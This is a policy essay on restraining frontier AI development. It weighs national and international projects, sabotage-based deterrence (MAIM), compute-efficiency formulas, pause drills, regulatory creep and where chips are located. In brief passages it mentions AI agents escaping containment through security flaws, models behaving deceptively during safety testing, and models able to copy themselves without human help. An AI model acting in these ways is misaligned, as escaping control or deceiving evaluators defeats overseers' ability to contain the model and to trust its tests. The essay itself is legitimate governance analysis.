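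Anton Leicht, in *Locked Down*, expects governments to take more control of frontier AI, whether or not they should. He would divide that control between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between the government and third parties. In a national project, the most useful division would give the legislature its own technical staff and its own power to order a stop. Otherwise the president could both run the project and decide whether it was safe.

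### An international project, or none

A project shared between countries would solve the secrecy problem among its members, because they would all own the same methods. No single head of state would command it. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively concludes that such a project is feasible and desirable. It includes a draft treaty in plain English, with a warning that the details are almost certainly wrong.

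The members would still have to restrain everyone outside the project, and its managers would have the only authorised frontier models. The multi-sovereign proposal is a useful addition because it gives states a separate off-switch. Without one, a government that lost a vote inside the project could not stop it.

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, would avoid having a project at all. He wants laws and security features in chips to enforce hard limits on the compute anyone may use to train or run AI. Developers could build "Tool AI", such as powerful systems for medicine or science, but not systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. Developers whose systems came close to that combination would be strictly liable for any harm, so they would have to pay for it even if they had been careful.

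If Aguirre's plan kept everyone from building the most dangerous systems, no one could monopolise them. The plan also postpones the hardest secrecy problem, because it doesn't need an international body to approve new frontier models every few months. But officials would have to decide which systems counted as tools, and a government could try to use that decision to get an exception for its own armed forces.

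### One state as the enforcer

In 2024, Amodei proposed a different route, which he called an "entente". A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, develop AI quickly and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips. It would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. Carlsmith quotes the plan and notes that, although Amodei wasn't focusing on AI safety, the coalition could use its superiority to enforce a halt.

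Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested something similar that year. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer to share the peaceful benefits of AI with China and other adversaries and promise not to interfere in their affairs. In return, they would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of AI.

These plans require the enforcer to race first and restrain others later. It might reach the dangerous stage before it had the power to stop anyone else. Once it had that power, no other country would be strong enough to stop it or make it keep its promises. If a president gained control of the enforcer's military AI in an executive coup, that superiority could extend the president's power over much of the world. Carlsmith worries most about plans of this kind, even when the dominant country or coalition is democratic.

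Rivals might also attack before the enforcer became dominant. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, argue that this risk could rise even if dominance is technically impossible, because it depends on whether other countries feel threatened. They suggest the United States could try to show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. That would be hard to reconcile with a plan to achieve military superiority.

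### Whether rivals have to race

Both a merged project and a dominant enforcer look more necessary if rivals will always race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so cooperation needs an outside enforcer. Carlsmith argues that AI may be different, because a country that builds dangerous AI could destroy itself too.

In his example, your country has a 50% risk of causing human extinction if it builds superintelligence first. The risk is 60% if your rival does, and 10% if neither of you rushes. Suppose extinction is worth 0 to you, a surviving world led by your country is worth 1, and one led by your rival is worth *r*. Suppose also that if both countries hold back and humanity survives, the value to you is halfway between 1 and *r*.

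If your rival rushes and wins, you can expect 0.4*r*, which is at most 0.4 as long as you prefer your own leadership. Winning the race gives you 0.5, so you would rush too. If your rival holds back, rushing still gives you 0.5, but restraint gives you 0.9 × (1 + *r*)/2. Restraint is better when *r* is above about 0.11. At *r* = 0.5, restraint gives you 0.675.

Each country would therefore want to slow down if it expected the other to do the same, and to rush if it didn't. Carlsmith compares this to a stag hunt, in which hunters catch the best prey only if they trust one another to stay at their posts. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites earlier researchers who likewise described the AI race as a trust dilemma.

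The sums also show why fear of a rival's power can undermine a halt. A government that considered living under its rival almost as bad as extinction would have an *r* close to zero and would rush even if the other side stopped. Terms that let one country decide when work restarts would have a similar effect, because the other country would gain less from restraint. A government that didn't believe AI could cause extinction might race whatever its rival did, so a halt would have to offer it something else, such as protection against a rival's bid for military supremacy.

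### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states could restrain one another without a treaty or a single enforcer. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), if one state made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin by secretly disrupting training runs, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. The threat of sabotage is meant to deter states from making such a bid.

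MAIM should appeal to people worried about concentrated power because it targets attempts to gain dominance and no single party controls it. A president who merged American developers into one project, for example, would have to expect resistance from Beijing.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that the means of sabotage already exist, because large data centres are hard to put underground, most AI companies have weak security, and the chip supply chain is fragile. They want states to make their threats clearer, with fully autonomous AI research as an important red line. States would keep discussing what they considered unacceptable and would avoid protecting their data centres in ways that a rival might see as a serious escalation. MAIM is meant to hold off dangerous development for some years, until countries can verify restraint more reliably.

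The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear balance in which each side could retaliate after an attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a simple formula to show what that ability does. Attacking first is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds

(*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*) / *p*

where *I* is the cost of attacking, *D* is the damage from retaliation and *p* is the chance that the first strike destroys the enemy's weapons. If *I* is 1 and *D* is 100, the prize must be worth 102 when *p* is 50%, but 910 when it is 10%. Secure weapons therefore make an attack much less attractive. The paper argues that an AGI race has no equivalent, because a country that built AGI first and controlled it would be too strong for anyone to punish.

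Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, since the sabotage would happen before the rival finished. That answers the objection, but it requires each country to know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that progress towards superintelligence is harder to observe than supporters of MAIM admit. A country that acted too early could start a war over an ordinary research project, while one that waited too long might lose the chance to act.

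In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He sees no clear threshold that would justify an attack. In an earlier reply to MAIM, he and two colleagues at the think tank RAND warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without precise lines. The United States hasn't specified exactly which cyberattack would provoke a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid. They also expect fully automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. Mazarr has the better argument about the threshold. METR's November finding that AI had nearly doubled Anthropic's rate of progress suggests that a rival may gain much of the benefit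 before its research becomes fully autonomous.

There is also disagreement about how much a state could gain from a lead in AI. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, questions whether one state could win a decisive advantage when the United States and China are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja think automated research could turn a short lead into an overwhelming one. If Wildeford and Delaney are right, sabotage would be a dangerous response to a smaller problem than Hendrycks and Khoja suppose.

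Better security could make MAIM even less stable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only missile attacks would remain as a threat, a situation they call "dangerously unstable". Developers need strong security to stop thieves and contain their own agents, and the events of 2026 gave them good reason to improve it. Those improvements could gradually remove the milder options MAIM relies on.

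Sabotage could produce the concentration of power it is meant to prevent. If a country's laboratories were under attack, its president could move them into guarded military sites and exclude outside evaluators. Foreign saboteurs would also act in their own government's interest, so they might spare an American plotter who promised to be friendly, or attack an accountable company because it was ahead.

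Mazarr proposes nearly the opposite of MAIM. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and each would spread out, hide and protect its data centres so that an attack would be less likely to succeed. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment at which one country could dominate the other. His plan would probably make war less likely, but dispersed and hidden data centres would be much harder to inspect during a halt.

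### What restraint could do for the balance of power

Carlsmith doesn't conclude that governments should give up on restraint. Unrestrained development also concentrates power in companies and governments. Aguirre fears that a handful of giant companies could absorb much of the economy and then either take over governments or be taken over by them. A halt could give legislatures, courts and auditors time to prepare. Even countries that aren't worried about losing control of AI might join a halt to stop a rival from gaining military supremacy.

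Carlsmith suggests making abuse less likely by dividing oversight among several independent bodies, giving their powers expiry dates and requiring transparency. Expiry dates would help most if they applied to an agency's authority as well as to each order, because an agency seeking renewal would have to defend how it had used its powers. Independent bodies would help less if one president appointed all their leaders.

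He leaves open whether restraint would reduce concentrated power overall, partly because checks on power can weaken during a halt, whereas safety researchers rarely know less after a year of work. A president could, for instance, spend a year-long halt replacing officials with existing AI systems. It is also harder to tell when a society is ready for powerful AI than when a particular technical problem has been solved.

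His caution is reasonable for restraint in general, but the effect of a particular halt depends on how it is designed, and whom it exempts can matter more than how long it lasts. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival, both progress at the same steady rate, and a halt lasts a year. If both stop, the leader is still six months ahead. If only the rival stops, the leader ends up 18 months ahead. If only the leader stops, it ends up six months behind.

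| Design choice | Reduces concentration | Increases concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Who must stop | Leading developers and government projects | Everyone except a national project or a favoured company |
| What must stop | Internal use as well as training | Public access, while insiders keep the best models |
| Who can restart work | Several independent parties, none of which benefits from the result | The head of the project or the dominant state |
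| How the halt is enforced | Inspection and shared control | One country's military superiority |
| How people use the time | They pass laws and set up independent audits | Leaders replace the people who could resist them |

Meeting these conditions is easier within one country than between rival countries, because a domestic regulator can examine secrets without owning a competing project. Internationally, negotiators may have to accept a less thorough safety assessment to keep projects separate. Baker and colleagues propose tests that reveal only whether a model passed. These would help with the parts of a safety case that inspectors can reduce to a test.

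The effect of a halt also depends on its timing. If all developers stop while several are close together, they remain competitors and can still check one another when work resumes. If they stop after one has pulled far ahead, the halt preserves that developer's advantage. To avoid protecting a monopoly, officials would then need to open its models to others or limit how it uses them.

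## Whether to build the capability before it is needed

The basic argument for preparing early is that a government that suddenly decides to halt AI has to work with the laws, inspectors and chips it already has. In June 2026 the United States had an export law that could cut off a customer in France but not a chief executive in California. Better tools take years to build. Locks on new chips, for instance, would cover most of the world's compute only some years after the first ones go on sale. The argument against preparing early is that officials who can halt AI may do so when they shouldn't, and may refuse to give up the power afterwards.

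### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Barnett lists 15 developments that would make it harder or impossible for governments to restrain AI later. He sorts them into four groups and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | None | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of chip production | Owners learning to defeat chip monitoring |
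| Limits on training | More efficient training methods; new kinds of AI that need far less compute, or that gain ability by running for longer | Training spread across many small sites; failure of restrictions on research | None |
| Dangerous models | Developing one; releasing one; releasing one that can survive and copy itself without people | None | None |
| Politics | None | Society depending on AI; changes in relations between states | AI companies' influence; states refusing inspections; weak enforcement |

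The five developments he rates almost impossible to reverse all involve knowledge or software, which people can copy. No government can make researchers forget a training method. Most of the political developments are easier to reverse because leaders can change their minds, although a war between the United States and China could rule out talks for years.

The developments also make one another worse. If governments lose track of chips, each improvement in training methods becomes more dangerous, because people can use it on more hidden hardware. If a developer trains a model that can automate AI research, restrictions on human researchers will achieve much less.

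Barnett doubts that anyone will recognise the last moment to act. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, how to predict a model's abilities before training it, or how to measure whether a model could start dangerous AI development without human help. Governments might discover a threshold only after passing it, so he wants them to act before the signs are clear.

This doesn't settle how early governments should act, because nobody knows where the threshold is. It may be decades away or already passed. METR's November finding on AI-assisted research suggests that Anthropic's models may be close to the kind Barnett considers dangerous. If governments have already missed the chance to prevent such models, they should put less effort into stopping training and more into monitoring how developers use their existing models. Anyone worried about concentrated power would want that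 monitoring even if the chance remained.

### How fast a compute limit wears out

Better training methods are the easiest of these developments to put into numbers. Suppose a dangerous model takes a certain amount of compute to train today, and a developer has only a share *s* of that amount. If training becomes *g* times as efficient every year, the compute needed after *t* years is 1/*g*ᵗ of today's. The developer can train the model once that fraction has fallen to *s*, which takes

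*t* = ln(1/*s*) / ln(*g*)

years. Barnett cites estimates of *g* from 3 to 60. A developer with a tenth of the compute would catch up in about 2.1 years at the low end of that range and 0.6 years, or about seven months, at the high end.

| Share of the compute needed today | Threefold a year | Tenfold a year | Sixtyfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 0.6 years | 0.3 years | 0.2 years |
| One tenth | 2.1 years | 1.0 year | 0.6 years |
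| One hundredth | 4.2 years | 2.0 years | 1.1 years |
| One thousandth | 6.3 years | 3.0 years | 1.7 years |

If efficiency triples each year, cutting a developer's share of compute to a tenth of what it was adds only 2.1 years to the time it needs to catch up, however small the share already is. Slowing research helps more. To keep a developer with a tenth of the compute from catching up for ten years, governments would have to hold efficiency gains to about 26% a year. A halt meant to last for decades would therefore depend heavily on limiting research, which is also the most intrusive part of MIRI's draft treaty.

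The real delay could be longer than the formula gives, because progress would probably slow during a halt and methods discovered on huge clusters may work less well on small ones. It could also be shorter if the developer acquired more chips. Doubling its hardware every year would cut the delay from 2.1 years to 1.3.

Waiting makes a limit on training harder to enforce, because the compute needed for a dangerous model keeps falling. If a government needs two years to set up inspections, that compute will have fallen by a factor of nine at the threefold rate, or 3,600 at the sixtyfold rate, before inspections begin. A training run that occupies 10,000 chips today would then occupy about 1,100 at the slower rate and three at the faster one. Inspectors could still hope to find 1,100 chips, but the draft treaty doesn't track clusters of fewer than 16. At the faster rate, a government that started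 preparing only when the danger was obvious would probably be too late to enforce any limit on training.

### Preparing without regulating yet

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, propose that governments avoid heavy regulation for now but build the ability to regulate well later. They work at the Institute for Law & AI, and their argument rests on four assumptions:

- AI could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and it could do so within ten years.
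- Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, or what its main risks and benefits will be.
- Because it would matter for national security, governments will end up overseeing it to some degree.
- Competent institutions take years to build.

Winter and Bullock use the word "radical" because they think governments should spend almost unlimited money, effort and political capital on preparation, provided it doesn't hold back innovation. They would accept a 95% chance of wasting the money on a measure, because a 5% chance of improving such an important transition would be worth far more. Their argument is persuasive for money but much less so for political capital. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, by their count, so its members have to choose which preparations come first.

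Most of the measures would give officials information and expertise. Developers would report safety results and security measures to a federal agency. Winter and Bullock calculate that under an earlier proposed rule, about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. Auditors would check the reports, and the law would protect employees who disclosed serious dangers even if no one had broken a law. The government would help developers guard their weights against theft. It would also hire more AI experts than it currently needs and keep a reserve of outside specialists for emergencies.

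They also want agencies rather than legislatures to define which models the rules cover. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese developer DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base of a leading model. An agency could have lowered the threshold faster than legislators, who would have needed a new bill.

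Winter and Bullock deliberately leave out new emergency powers. They take the risk of concentrated power seriously and cite the Department of War's treatment of Anthropic as an example of what emergency powers can do. In their view, the government appears to have used authority meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish an American company over a contract. They also note that a government might legitimately need to take the same steps in a real emergency.

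Their caution is understandable, but the example also shows the limits of withholding new powers, since the administration used existing laws to put pressure on Anthropic. A government with better information and no proper power to halt AI would improvise again. It would be safer to create a narrow power early, one that requires a judge's approval and comes with a ban on using other laws for the same purpose, than to hope that a president in a crisis won't find a substitute. Legislators can also write fairer rules before they know which company the first order will affect.

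### A test for early measures

IFP reaches a similar position from the July open letter on pacing. It finds the risks of automated AI research uncertain but serious enough to justify some preparation. It also warns that an unprepared government might respond to public anger with a crude measure, such as a broad ban on new data centres. This gives people who dislike regulation a reason to support early work. IFP would judge each measure by five criteria:

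1. It focuses on serious and irreversible harms.
2. It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
3. It is useful even if the risks of automated research turn out to be small.
4. It doesn't put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
5. It doesn't create a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

IFP recommends 23 measures that it believes meet these criteria. They include public reporting on automated research, better defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, and tighter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. The United States would also use its dialogue with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement.

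Two of the recommendations would directly build a pause capability. Under the first, Congress would give CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, at least $84 million a year and let it advise senior officials directly. Anthropic spent that much on compute about every two days in the first half of 2026. The second would create a consortium, led jointly by CAISI and industry, to develop technology for checking what chips are doing. It would provide test hardware, run prize competitions and coordinate the construction of a data centre whose work outsiders could fully verify.

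If automated research crossed a danger threshold, IFP would have the government encourage developers to move computing power and staff to serving customers, building new applications or making AI safer, rather than simply halt the research. Using them to serve customers would also narrow the gap between the AI available to insiders and to the public. However, IFP leaves the thresholds to later analysis, and Barnett's doubts about measuring dangerous abilities suggest that setting them will be the hard part.

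### Pilots and rehearsals

The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could require companies to slow down today with almost no preparation. Preparation would mainly make the rules work better and cost less. This weakens the claim that everything must be ready in advance, at least for domestic rules. The argument applies best to the simplest option, which requires companies to use all their compute for outside customers. A cap on assessed risk would need qualified assessors, and there aren't enough of them yet.

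The group would generally introduce the simplest rules first and the harder ones later. The share of compute for published safety research would start low and rise later, so the early period would in effect be a pilot. Little would be lost if companies spent the whole initial share on making models more capable, and before the share rose, auditors could learn what companies try to pass off as safety work.

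A halt also needs rehearsal, because an untested order may fail in unexpected ways. In a useful drill, each frontier developer would stop internal use of its best model for a day while outside observers timed the shutdown and looked for copies still running. The observers would then check the restart, which companies have handled worse than the stop. OpenAI's September pause suggests a one-day stop would not be too disruptive.

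Even a one-day drill could be abused. A president could schedule it just before a rival's product launch, or excuse an ally by citing urgent government work. All developers should therefore stop on the same day, chosen by public lottery. An executive with a secret project would also learn from each drill which records the observers examine, so observers should vary their checks from one drill to the next.

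Some people want to save any real pause until later because safety researchers would then have better AI to work with, current models aren't yet dangerous, and an early pause might use up "pausing credit" or turn the public against AI safety. *AI pause: the case for ASAP* describes these reasons and finds them all questionable. Much of this dispute doesn't affect whether to build a pause capability, because a government can build and test one without deciding when to use it. A short drill would use up little public patience, and might even save some by making a longer halt less chaotic.

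### Whether the powers would keep growing

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that regulators would stay within their limits. In *AI pause regs look risky*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that an agency created for AI could end up regulating most computer software and hardware. He reasons that many kinds of software could give people powerful help, and that agencies have often expanded even when public opinion and the technology were stable.

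Efficiency gains also support his argument. As the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, a regulator has to watch smaller and smaller developers to provide the same protection, so the agency would grow even if everyone in it were honest.

Hanson mentions that one way to avoid this is to regulate only the most powerful systems at any given time, relaxing the rules for older models as the frontier advances. He thinks this might make sense if only the most powerful systems were dangerous. This approach wouldn't stop an amateur from using an old model to make a weapon, but it suits the threat of concentrated power fairly well, because much of that threat comes from one group having better AI than everyone else. A law against secret loyalties would still have to cover older models in ministries and armed forces.

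American emergency law shows how long a temporary power can last. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. President Carter declared one over Iran in 1979, and it was still in force more than 45 years later because his successors kept renewing it. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto the resolution, as Trump did in 2019 to keep the emergency he had declared at the Mexican border.

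An expiry date does little if the person who holds the power can renew it alone. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would make the finding needed for each 90-day renewal, although courts could review it. The agency's authority to halt AI should also lapse after a few years unless Congress votes to keep it, so that a president couldn't preserve it with a veto.

Winter and Bullock expect elected officials to prevent abuse, and in the United States they name Congress and the White House. Congress might prevent it. White House oversight could restrain an overzealous agency, but it would not stop a president who wanted to use the agency against a rival.

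### Whether a temporary halt would end

In *This Time Is Always Different*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson says that nobody has seen a committee with the power to delay a big change allow it once it seemed safe. He says such committees have typically blocked change indefinitely, and he finds the powers needed for a global pause "scary huge".

His claim about committees is too strong. The recombinant DNA pause of the 1970s ended with rules for resuming the work, and a committee at the US National Institutes of Health helped relax those rules over the following years. In 2014 the US government stopped funding certain experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, and in 2017 it allowed funding again under a new review process.

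But some pauses become permanent. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium and shut its oldest nuclear reactors, which never restarted. The government decided within those three months to phase out nuclear power, and the last German reactors closed in 2023. Many German voters wanted the reactors to stay shut, whereas the DNA researchers wanted to resume their work and helped write the rules for doing so.

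After a halt, powerful AI companies and their millions of customers would press for a restart. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) thinks an extremely long halt is unlikely, though she admits she may be missing something. She compares people who worry about it to someone on fire who refuses water for fear of never getting warm again. She also thinks regulating too little would do far more harm than regulating too much.

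Grace is probably right that a halt on all developers would meet growing resistance. A halt on only some is more likely to last, because the developers still allowed to work would profit from it and could lobby to keep it. How long a halt lasts also depends on the rule for restarting. If a company had to prove its model was safe, it might never succeed, since the model could behave deceptively during testing. A rule that required specific tests and precautions would be easier to satisfy but would give less assurance.

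A law could also make training resume by default after a halt. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends company pauses in which training resumes if other developers don't join. Governments could adopt a similar rule for a national halt, with independent experts judging what foreign developers had done. The president shouldn't be the judge, because a president could easily free an allied developer from the halt by making false claims about a foreign rival.

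### Whether the rules would rest on guesses

Governments have often misjudged new technology. Winter and Bullock give the example of the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which Congress passed to deal with home taping. Personal computers soon made the law mostly obsolete, and the same could happen to a compute limit. Hanson adds that people learn about AI mainly by using it, so they would learn little during a pause.

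One reader of Overcoming Bias replied that companies in a hurry make careless mistakes, and that slowing down would give them time to apply safety ideas they already have. The reader attributed nearly half the risk of an unregulated race to such mistakes. That figure is a guess, but OpenAI's agents did escape through flaws that the company fixed once it stopped to look for them. Researchers could also keep studying existing models during a halt on training.

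Hanson is opposed largely because he sees little chance of AI killing everyone soon. He would rely mostly on making people and companies liable for the damage their AI causes. Liability might deter a careless developer, but it would not deter someone who planned to seize power and control the courts before the case came to trial.

Uncertainty is a better reason to delay writing detailed rules than to delay building the means to enforce them. Inspectors who can count chips will be useful whether the right limit turns out to be high or low, and so will trained testers.

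### Keeping chips where inspectors can find them

Another reader pointed out to Hanson that countries have controlled nuclear weapons without a world government. Hanson answered that few people could ever make them or get the materials, whereas far more can make or rent powerful AI. Barnett's recommendations amount to keeping the materials for AI scarce too.

He would have governments discourage direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encourage those buyers to rent computing power from large cloud companies, so that the chips stay in a small number of data centres that inspectors could find. He would also keep the number of chip producers small and allow chipmaking equipment to spread only to countries likely to accept inspections. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* likewise describes the concentrated supply of computing power as a source of leverage.

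The drawback is that control of AI would also stay in few hands. Five companies already own most of the world's AI compute, and Barnett's policy would send them more customers. He doesn't count this as a drawback, though his list of 15 dangers includes the growing influence of AI companies, which he expects to lobby against restraint. His policy would make a halt easier to carry out, but it would also enrich some of the companies most likely to oppose one.

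Part of this conflict disappears if lawmakers treat the location of chips separately from their ownership.

| | Few owners | Many owners |
|---|---|---|
| Few sites | Easy to inspect; a small group controls most AI | Easy to inspect; control is spread out, but site operators can cut people off |
| Many sites | Hard to inspect; a small group still controls most AI | Hard to inspect; hard for anyone to control, including a government with good reason to order a halt |

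Barnett's policy leads towards few sites with few owners, but it would be better for those sites to have many owners. Small buyers could own their chips but keep them in registered, shared data centres, as MIRI's draft treaty would allow. The law could forbid the operators of these sites to disconnect a tenant without a court order. It could also limit how much of the world's new compute any one company may buy. Inspections would be somewhat slower because each building would have more tenants to check.

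Even with many owners, a few large sites would be an attractive target. A president with loyal troops could occupy 20 data centres more easily than 2,000. Putting the sites in several countries would reduce that danger, although each host government would still control those on its territory.

Chip production is harder to spread out. A chip factory costs so much that the industry would probably have few suppliers even without government help, and each new supplier would make chips harder to count. Governments could instead regulate access to chips by requiring the main suppliers to offer every registered buyer the same terms and to publish their large sales. Export controls need a similar safeguard, because officials could easily start treating "likely to accept inspections" as "friendly to the current US administration".

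Letting people keep a few chips at home or in an office would provide a different kind of protection. Small clusters couldn't compete with a leading developer that has more than a million chips, but a university, newspaper or opposition party could use one to run an open-weight model if a cloud company cut off its access. The draft treaty allows this by exempting clusters of fewer than 16 chips.

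That exemption would not stay safe for long. If training became three times as efficient each year, about five chips could do after one year what 16 can do today, and two could do it after two years. At the sixtyfold rate, one chip would be enough within the first year. To keep the exemption, governments would have to slow research into training methods or accept a growing chance that someone could train a dangerous model undetected.
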